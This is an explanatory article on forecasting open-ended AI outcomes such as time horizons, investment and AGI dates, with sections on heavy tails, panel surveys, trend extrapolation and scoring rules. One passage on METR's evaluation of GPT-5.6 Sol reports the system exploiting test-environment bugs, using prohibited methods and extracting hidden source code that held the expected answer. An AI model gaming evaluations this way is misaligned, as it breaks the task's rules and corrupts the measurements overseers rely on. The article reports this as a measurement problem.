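# Forecasting open-ended AI outcomes: calibration and skewed payoffs

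## What makes an AI outcome open-ended

Forecasting open-ended AI outcomes means assigning probabilities to quantities with no fixed upper limit, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, the revenue an AI company earns or the number of people an AI-related accident kills. The methods come largely from weather forecasting, insurance and finance, where people have long had to state probabilities for wind speed, flood damage and portfolio losses. Much of the difficulty comes from a few extreme cases, which can be too rare to appear in a forecaster's track record and large enough to determine whether a policy or an investment was worthwhile.

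### Three kinds of question

The simplest forecasting question has two possible answers, and a probability forecast gives the chance of one of them as a single number. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date. Superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave a probability of 2.3%, and experts in the field gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

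Other questions are about quantities with both a floor and a ceiling. A system's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, runs from 0 to 100%, so a forecast of it can't be wrong by more than 100 points. For example, if a forecaster expects 40% and the system scores 90%, the error is 50 points.

The possible error in forecasting an open-ended quantity has no such maximum. The main AI example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains the measurement in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks and runs the AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.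 A 50% horizon of two hours therefore measures how hard the tasks are, and the system itself may finish them much faster. A harder and longer task is always conceivable, so the horizon has no upper limit. Company valuations, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, have no upper limit either.

No disaster can kill more people than are alive, so the number of deaths has a ceiling. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, still treats the number as open-ended, arguing that the ceiling is too remote to matter in practice. That seems a reasonable convention, although the ceiling becomes relevant below, in the discussion of the mean.

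A limit on what people can measure is a separate issue. In May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The update itself is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and the rest of its title says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

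### What a forecast states, and what settles it

A forecast of a quantity needs a distribution rather than a single probability, which means assigning a probability to every range of values the quantity might take. People usually report the distribution as a few quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling at or below, and the 50% quantile is the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a good example. The institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Those years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 at all, to which the median expert gave 80%. So the overall chance of AGI by 2050 comes to roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and a reader who takes 2050 as the even-odds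 date has misread the forecast. (The figure is rough because both inputs are medians over many people's separate answers.)

Exceedance probability is the probability that a quantity is larger than a given threshold. In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. A forecaster whose median is 3.4 hours gives a 50% probability to a longer horizon, but that median doesn't determine the probability they give to one above 10 hours. As a hypothetical example, two forecasters with the same 3.4-hour median could put that probability at 1% and 20%.

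The mean weights every possible value by its probability, so it is more sensitive to extreme values than the median. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI incident has a 90% chance of causing $1 million of damage, a 9% chance of causing $10 million and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion. The median is $1 million, but the mean is $11.8 million, of which $10 million comes from the 1% case.

Checking any of this requires resolution, which means settling a question by a stated rule once the outcome is known. The AGI question resolves on whether more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists, under a definition that fixes the human standard, the share of tasks and the maximum cost. Time horizons are estimated with a statistical model, so they are less objective than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the 50% horizons of 26 AI systems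 on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and his estimates did better on data held back from the fit. He also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A question about "the time horizon at the end of 2026" needs to specify the task set, the success rate and the fitting method, or two careful judges may resolve it differently.

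### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when events given probability p occur with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). For example, if a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 should happen. When each forecast is a distribution, the outcome should fall below the forecaster's 10% quantile a tenth of the time over many forecasts, below the median half of the time, and so on.

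A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of all questions resolve as yes. A forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between the questions. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecasts. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) make this distinction and recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

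They also ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds that shows how much the quantile check for calibration can miss. In each round, the computer draws a number representing the current state of the weather, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knows the number and issues the correct curve. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues the same wider curve every time. Both pass the check, though the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are about 3.3 units wide and the other's about 4.7 (widths calculated from the two curves). An "unfocused" forecaster blends the correct curve with a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random. Each of these blended forecasts is biased, but the biases cancel over the run, so this forecaster also passes.

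### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the largest values lie. It is short for some quantities, such as human height, and long for others, such as city population. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest US city had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

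The two cases differ in how fast the exceedance probability falls. In an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, every step of the same size cuts it by the same fraction. If the mean is 1, going from 1 to 2 cuts the exceedance probability by 63%, and so does going from 10 to 11. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and thin-tailed otherwise.

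The standard heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum value m,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where α is the tail index. Here equal multiples matter and equal steps do not: with α = 2, doubling x divides the exceedance probability by four, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. (Newman uses an exponent that is larger by one, so the indices below are his minus one.) Plenty of heavy-tailed quantities do not follow a Pareto distribution. Newman's own counterexample is the abundance of North American bird species, which probably follows a lognormal, a distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity has a bell curve.

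How much of the mean comes from the largest cases? For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the largest fraction q of cases begins at the value m·q^(−1/α). The average of all cases beyond any point x is x·α/(α−1). Multiplying that average by q and dividing by the overall mean, m·α/(α−1), leaves

share = q^(1−1/α).

For the exponential distribution, the same steps give q(1 + ln(1/q)). The table's illustrative numbers are calculated from the formulas, with q set to 1% and all three distributions scaled to a mean of 1.

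| Distribution, mean 1 | Median | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Share of the mean from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.69 | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero | 6% |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 0.71 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 | 10% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.1 | 0.17 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 2,200 | 66% |

A heavy tail becomes a problem as its tail index approaches 1. At an index of 2, the largest 1% of cases contribute only a little more of the mean than in the exponential case, and the median is almost the same. Indices near 1 are realistic, since Newman's estimate for the wealth of the richest Americans is about 1.1. The rule that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth corresponds to an index of about 1.16, by a formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025), and at that index the top 1% would hold about 53%.

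The mean is infinite when the index α is 1 or less. With α = 1 and a minimum of 1, a value has a 90% chance of falling between 1 and 10, a 9% chance of falling between 10 and 100, and a 0.9% chance of falling between 100 and 1,000. Each tenfold band is a tenth as likely as the one before, but its values are ten times larger, so every band adds the same amount, about 2.3, to the mean. Because there are infinitely many bands, the sum grows without limit. With α below 1, each band adds more than the last. With α = 2, each band adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the mean is 2.

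Newman's figures for 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 have a tail index of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.09, which is below the threshold of 1 for a finite mean. He measures intensity as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries at war. Any finite record has an average, but Newman explains that an average from this kind of data is a poor guide to what another such record would show, because it depends heavily on the largest case. According to *Power-laws in economy and finance*, the ratio of the largest value to a typical one grows as N^(1/α), where N is the number of cases and α is the tail index. At an index of 0.8, ten times as many cases make the largest value about 18 times as large, so the average keeps rising as the record gets longer.

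The standard error covers only sampling error, not the doubt about whether a power law is the right model. The true mean is finite, because war intensity cannot exceed 10,000 deaths per 10,000 people. But its value depends heavily on how intensities are distributed between the worst war in the data, at 382, and that ceiling, a range where the record has no cases.

### Rare events, heavy tails and skewed payoffs

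Discussions of extreme risk often conflate rare events, heavy-tailed quantities and skewed payoffs. A rare event either happens or doesn't, and has a low probability. Olympiad gold was a rare event by the superforecasters' estimate of 2.3%, but that figure doesn't measure how much it would matter. "Heavy-tailed" describes a quantity over its range of sizes, and the quantity itself need not be rare. Every town has a population, for example. A payoff is the gain or loss attached to an outcome, and it is skewed when the possible results on one side are far larger than on the other. The skew depends on the holder's position. The buyer of a stock option can lose only the purchase price and may gain many times that, while the seller faces the reverse. Taleb remarks that such an option can be attractive even with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever paying.

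Any of these can occur without the others. A lottery ticket with a fixed prize combines a rare event and a skewed payoff but has no heavy tail. An option on a thin-tailed quantity still has a skewed payoff. An insurer that covers AI damage up to, say, $10 million has a capped loss even if the damage is heavy-tailed, and someone else bears the rest.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) splits a forecast of extremes into occurrence (the chance that the outcome passes a high threshold) and severity (how far past the threshold it goes if it does). A rare-event forecast covers only occurrence, while severity depends on how heavy the tail is. By Taleb's formulas, damage that has passed a high threshold K averages K plus a constant if the distribution is exponential, 2K if it is Pareto with index 2, and 11K if it is Pareto with index 1.1. A forecaster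 could therefore know exactly how likely damage is to exceed $1 billion and still not know whether to expect $2 billion or $11 billion when it does (illustrative numbers).

### From forecast to decision

Someone produces a forecast from a trend, a model or plain judgement. Several people's forecasts can be merged into one, often before the outcome is known, and scores from earlier questions can determine whose forecast gets more weight. Someone then uses the result by attaching payoffs to the possible outcomes and choosing, for instance, how much insurance to buy. After the question resolves, a formula scores the forecast against the outcome.

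Choices made at one stage limit the next. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises its panel's forecasts by medians so that one panelist's extreme number doesn't dominate the result. But an insurer pricing cover for AI damage needs the mean, which can't be calculated from medians alone.

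## How forecasts of AI progress are made

Most forecasts of AI progress come from fitting a trend to past measurements, surveying a panel, simulating AI development, or collecting probability distributions on a public platform. Two methods that agree may be relying on the same evidence, because panelists often see past data before they answer and simulations usually start from the trend in that data.

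### Fitting a trend

A trend forecast needs a series of measurements and a curve that continues it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used the 50% time horizons of leading AI systems released between 2019 and early 2025, which ran from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. This amounts to assuming that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

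H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon now, t is the time ahead and D is the doubling time. They estimated D at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single system's horizon, because tasks that are too easy would lengthen every system's measured horizon by a similar factor and hardly change the slope.

The slope depends on the period and the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. With the larger set, it found a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old set had given 109 days for systems released since 2024.

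The table shows how much these differences matter. It starts from a horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's (2026) March estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives the wait until the horizon reaches 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of human work. The calculations are illustrative, and the bottom row weights the three doubling times equally.

| Doubling time | Systems behind the estimate | Horizon after one year | Wait until 167 hours |
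|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 206 hours | 338 days |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 83 hours | 498 days |
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 41 hours | 786 days |
| Mean of the three results | | 110 hours | 541 days |

After only one year, the highest forecast is five times the lowest.

All three rows also assume that growth stays exponential. METR defends this choice by noting that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because there is no sign of a slowdown yet. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about when growth will slow.

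Some evidence suggests that the growth rate itself is changing. METR spent nearly three months examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That result concerns an index of benchmarks, not time horizons, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public version. As an illustration, if the same factors applied to a 131-day doubling time, a 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 150 hours at 1.3 times the old rate, 570 hours at twice the rate and 3,900 hours at three times the rate.

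A trend in benchmark results may also not hold for ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that their trend would reach a one-month horizon in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. They say most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real ones, and the interval includes neither. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

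### What an uncertain growth rate does to the forecast

In the table, the mean horizon after a year is 110 hours and the median is 83. The mean is higher because growth compounds. If g = 1/D is the number of doublings per year, the horizon after t years is H = H₀ · 2^(gt). One extra doubling per year doubles the one-year horizon and one fewer halves it, so a faster rate adds more hours than an equally slower rate removes.

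Suppose that 1, 3 and 5 doublings per year are equally likely. After a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 24, 96 or 384 hours. The rates are symmetric around 3, but the resulting horizons have a median of 96 hours and a mean of 168. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a convex function (one that curves upwards, like 2^(gt)) is at least as large as the function's value at the mean input.

If g follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the horizon follows a lognormal distribution, and

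mean ÷ median = exp((σ · t · ln 2)² / 2).

If σ is one doubling per year, the mean is 1.3 times the median after one year, 2.6 times after two and 8.7 times after three. The longer the forecast horizon, the more the mean depends on growth rates that the forecaster considers unlikely.

The mean can even be infinite. Say a forecaster puts a bell curve on the doubling time itself, centred on 131 days with a standard deviation of 40 days, and discards the negative values. The probability density at a doubling time of zero is then tiny but positive. So there is some number c above zero such that the density is at least c for all doubling times between 0 and some small value ε. Those doubling times contribute at least this much to the mean horizon:

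H₀ · c · ∫ 2^(t/D) dD, from D = 0 to ε

Substituting g = 1/D turns it into

H₀ · c · ∫ 2^(tg) / g² dg, from g = 1/ε to infinity.

Because 2^(tg) grows exponentially, much faster than g², the expression inside the integral increases without limit, and the integral is infinite. This holds for any t above zero, even one day ahead.

The mean of 2^(tg) can be infinite even if the density of the doubling time D falls to zero at D = 0. If D is lognormal, for example, then g = 1/D is lognormal too, and at large g its density falls too slowly to offset the exponential growth of 2^(tg).

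The mean horizon is infinite only because of very short doubling times, for which there are no data. A forecaster can rule them out by setting a minimum doubling time, but then the mean depends on that minimum. For example, a forecaster might give a doubling time of 131 days a 99% chance and one of 30 days a 1% chance. If the horizon starts at 12 hours, its mean after a year is about 630 hours. If the unlikely doubling time is 20 days instead of 30, the mean is about 37,500 hours. The median is 83 hours in both cases, which is a good reason to report trend forecasts as medians and other quantiles.

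Forecasting a date instead of a level avoids much of this. The wait until a fixed target is D · log₂(target/H₀). This is proportional to the doubling time D, so a very short doubling time only brings the date close to today. In the table, the mean wait is only 9% longer than the median wait. Dates have the opposite weakness, because growth might stall and never reach the target.

### Where the measurements run out

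All three one-year horizons in the table exceed METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, as the news site The Decoder noted, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, and it used estimates for the rest.

Near this ceiling, the horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Excluding publicly available tasks, which is also defensible, reduced the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

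A more extreme case came in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the system exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting these runs as failures, as METR usually does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

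At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 600 days. How rule-breaking is treated can therefore matter more to a forecast than a year of progress, and a question's resolution rule needs to cover it too. Longer tasks raise the limit on what can be measured, but METR says that building tasks and timing people on them are both very expensive.

### Asking a panel

A panel can forecast quantities that have no long series of past data. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys on AGI and time horizons use its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. In the first three surveys, the panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute invited experts based on criteria such as citations, papers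 at leading conferences and work on major AI models. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The surveys are roughly monthly and have five or six questions each. Panelists see relevant past data and the rule for resolving each question. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and prizes for accuracy give them a reason to state what they believe.

People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who don't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people concerned about AI risk, were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI companies were 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences within a category. For example, the company staff who answered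 might have different views from their colleagues who didn't.

For most quantities, LEAP asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. For example, the median expert's quantiles for global private investment in AI in 2030 were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. To combine the answers, the institute fits a distribution to each expert's quantiles and then averages the distributions into a single pooled one. The variance of the pooled distribution has two parts:

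total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Across all questions of this type, 49% of the variation comes from the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. A summary that gives only the spread of the experts' medians therefore leaves out about half of it. For example, on the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution from 7.3% to 34.6%.

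Three quartiles contain almost no information about the tail. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster's quartiles for AI investment are the figures given above: $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. A lognormal distribution that closely matches these answers gives about a 1 in 2,300 chance of investment above $2 trillion. A distribution with the same quartiles and a Pareto tail of index 2 above $400 billion gives a 1 in 100 chance. Both fit the answers, so the probability of a very large outcome depends on the choice of curve. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled distributions depend on this kind of assumption, especially in the tails.

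It can help to ask for the probability that a quantity will exceed a given value, rather than for the value at a given probability, as quantile questions do. With enough questions, either format would trace out the same distribution. But a single question about the chance of investment above $2 trillion would distinguish the two curves in the example, which no question about the middle half of the distribution can do. However, someone must choose the threshold, and respondents may take that choice as a hint about which values are plausible. LEAP uses the probability format mainly for events. It asked for the probability that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The median expert said 60%.

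The panel's answers can also conflict when it forecasts both a level and a date. The median expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began that survey in April, so the forecast implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to the long-run trend. Yet the median expert didn't expect 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more until 2030, which implies a doubling time of 2.4 to 3.2 years after 2026. These are medians of separate answers, so they may not describe any one person, and some experts may really have expected a sharp slowdown. It seems at least as likely that many didn't check one answer against the other.

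### Dates that may never come

The same survey had to deal with an event that might not happen at all. Asking for a median date of AGI makes little sense to someone who thinks AGI will probably never exist. That is why LEAP's AGI dates are conditional on arrival before 2100. Call the probability of arrival before 2100 p, and let G(t) be the chance that the event has happened by year t, given that it happens before 2100. The overall chance of the event by year t is

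F(t) = p · G(t).

With the median expert's p of 80%, the overall chance by the conditional median of 2050 is only roughly 40%. The unconditional median is the year when F(t) reaches 50%, which requires G(t) = 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional median and the conditional 75% quantile of 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the date a headline would probably quote.

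Because F(t) can't exceed 80%, the forecast has no 90% quantile before 2100. If p were below 50%, it would have no median before 2100 either. A mean date isn't a useful summary, because any chance of "never" makes it infinite, and a mean over only the cases in which AGI arrives leaves that chance out. Readers need either p and the conditional quantiles or the overall probability for several fixed years.

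### Simulating AI development

A simulation model replaces the fixed trend with assumptions about what drives progress. The best-known one comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The model uses the growth of time horizons to forecast the date of the first "Automated Coder", an AI system that could take over an AI company's programming. An important parameter is how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

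A much simpler model shows why. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes D days, then n doublings take

D · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) days,

or n · D days if r is exactly 1. Take a starting horizon of 12 hours, a first doubling of 131 days and a target of 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, which is 14 doublings away. (All of these values are illustrative.) With r = 1, the target is 5 years off. With r = 0.9, it is 2.8 years off, and with r = 1.1 it is 10 years off. A forecaster would struggle to tell these values of r apart from two or three noisy doublings. Any r below 1 also makes the horizon infinite on a finite date, after D/(1 − r) days. For r = 0.9, that is 3.6 years.

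Simulations can also include the feedback that arises because AI systems help to build their successors. The usual measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up programming. Higher uplift speeds up research, which makes the horizon grow faster and raises uplift further.

Measuring uplift is difficult. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence because an individual's gain isn't the whole company's gain. For example, if programming takes half of all research time and becomes 12 times faster while the other half doesn't change, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. A model that used 12 as the speed-up for all research would give dates that are far too early.

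Forecasters can also use developers' revenue as an input. Revenue pays for computing power, so they can use it to project how long developers can keep increasing their spending. They can also use it to check the benchmarks, since customers should be willing to pay a great deal for a system that can do most of a programmer's job. But to get a date from revenue, forecasters must also assume how much revenue corresponds to a given level of capability.

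The main criticism of the AI Futures model is that it assumes faster-than-exponential growth. METR points out that there is little data on how growth will depart from an exponential. Early results also looked bad for the original AI 2027 curve. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in the online discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another reader replied that the faster-than-exponential curve showed a horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year.

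In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam makes a broader objection. He argues that the length of real internal tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. His argument mainly challenges the step from benchmark results to automated research, on which the model's dates depend. It doesn't show that the benchmark trend has slowed, because METR's horizon is a different quantity.

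The reply to the first criticism is that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if AGI is possible. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity on a finite date. METR calls this a good argument, but it doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential for another decade first, so the argument supports a value of r below 1 eventually but not a value of 0.9 today.

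### Collecting distributions on a public platform

On a public platform such as Metaculus, anyone can register and enter a probability distribution for an open question, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. Participants can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives, whereas panel members have to wait for the next survey. Participants also build up track records. Murphy and colleagues explain that some of LEAP's superforecasters earned that status through their accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

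The weakness of public forecasting platforms is that participants select themselves and choose which questions to answer. LEAP can compare its respondents with the people it invited and reweight the respondents, but a public platform has no list of invitees. Its community forecast can therefore shift because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

Open-ended quantities cause another problem because participants usually draw their distributions over a range set by the question writer. If the range is open at the top, they can also assign a probability to values above it, but they can't specify how far above. Suppose the range for a time horizon ends at 1,000 hours and someone puts 5% above that. That 5% adds 100 hours to the mean forecast if the values in it average 2,000 hours, and 100,000 hours if they average 2 million.

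## How forecasts are scored

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Tournament organisers average these numbers over many questions to rank forecasters and award prizes. The choice of formula therefore affects what forecasters report and how accurate they appear.

### Proper scoring rules

The simplest rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, can reward them for stating probabilities they don't believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. Someone who knows the die is fair believes a six has a probability of about 17%. They would average 0.72 per roll by stating 17%, 0.80 by stating 5%, and 0.83 by stating 0%.

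A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states q. The expected score is

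p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Only q = p therefore minimizes the expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0. The expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), rises with q until q reaches p and then falls, so the log score is strictly proper too. For the die, a forecast of 17% scores −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

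### Scores near zero

The two rules differ most for unlikely events. The table compares forecasts of 1% and 0.1%.

| | Brier score, 1% | Brier score, 0.1% | Log score, 1% | Log score, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Event happens | 0.980 | 0.998 | −4.6 | −6.9 |

If one forecast gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the log and Brier rules both score them almost the same when the event doesn't happen. When it does, their log scores differ by 2.3 and their Brier scores by only 0.018.

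Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and a forecaster states 1%. By the formula above, this worsens the expected Brier score by 0.009², or 0.000081. Stating 50.9% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by the same amount, although overstating a risk tenfold is usually a much more serious mistake. With the log score, the expected penalty for the tenfold error is about 40 times the penalty for the error near 50%.

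*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference between the Brier and log scores by describing practically every proper rule for yes-or-no questions as a weighted sum of penalties at different decision thresholds. Someone with a threshold of 1% takes precautions whenever the forecast is above 1%, which makes sense if missing the event is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those below 1% get 1% of the total weight. The log score weights a threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 0.1% gets about 250 times the weight of one of 50%.

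The log score therefore suits rare and very harmful events, because people preparing for them have to act on low probabilities. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log-based scoring rules for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, partly because these rules are more sensitive to accuracy at low probabilities.

The drawback is that the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens, their average log score is minus infinity, however good their other forecasts are. This happened in a comparison of solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analysed. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its mean log score was minus infinity, against Trinity's −0.587.

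The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. The economist Reinhard Selten considered this penalty unacceptable, while Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock see it as appropriate for someone who wrongly declares a catastrophe impossible. Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, which limits the worst log score to −6.9. But a forecaster who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance then has to enter the same 0.1% as someone who thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

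Some scholars would go further and penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. The Brier formula shows what this would do. If the penalty is w times as large when the event happens, the expected penalty is lowest at

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If missed catastrophes are penalized ten times as heavily (w = 10), a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by stating 9.2%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would keep the scoring rule proper and let policymakers account for the greater harm of a missed catastrophe when they use the forecast. That seems right, since policymakers can apply their own weights to an honest 1%, but they can't easily recover it from 9.2% unless they know how each forecaster responded to the penalty.

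### Scoring a whole distribution

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of the year will be 2 hours, a 40% chance of 4 hours and a 20% chance of 8 hours. The Brier score requires a yes-or-no event, such as a horizon above 5 hours, which has a 20% chance under this forecast. The log score uses the probability the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. Any exact value has zero probability under a continuous distribution, so the log score is then ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the outcome.

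The quantile score, also called the pinball score, applies to one stated quantile. If a forecaster states the value v for the quantile at level τ, the score is

τ(y − v) if y is at least v, and (1 − τ)(v − y) if y is below v.

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, an outcome one hour above the stated value adds nine times as much to the score as an outcome one hour below it. The expected score is therefore lowest when the stated value is the 90% quantile.

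The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the outcome. If F(x) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the statement "the quantity will be at most x". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, so it is proper as well. If the horizon turns out to be 8 hours, F is 0.4 between 2 and 4 hours and 0.8 between 4 and 8 hours. The CRPS is therefore 0.4² × 2 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.88 hours.

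| Rule | Part of the forecast it uses | Score if the horizon is 4 hours | Score if it is 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 20% chance of more than 5 hours | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Log | Probability of the outcome | −0.92 | −1.61 |
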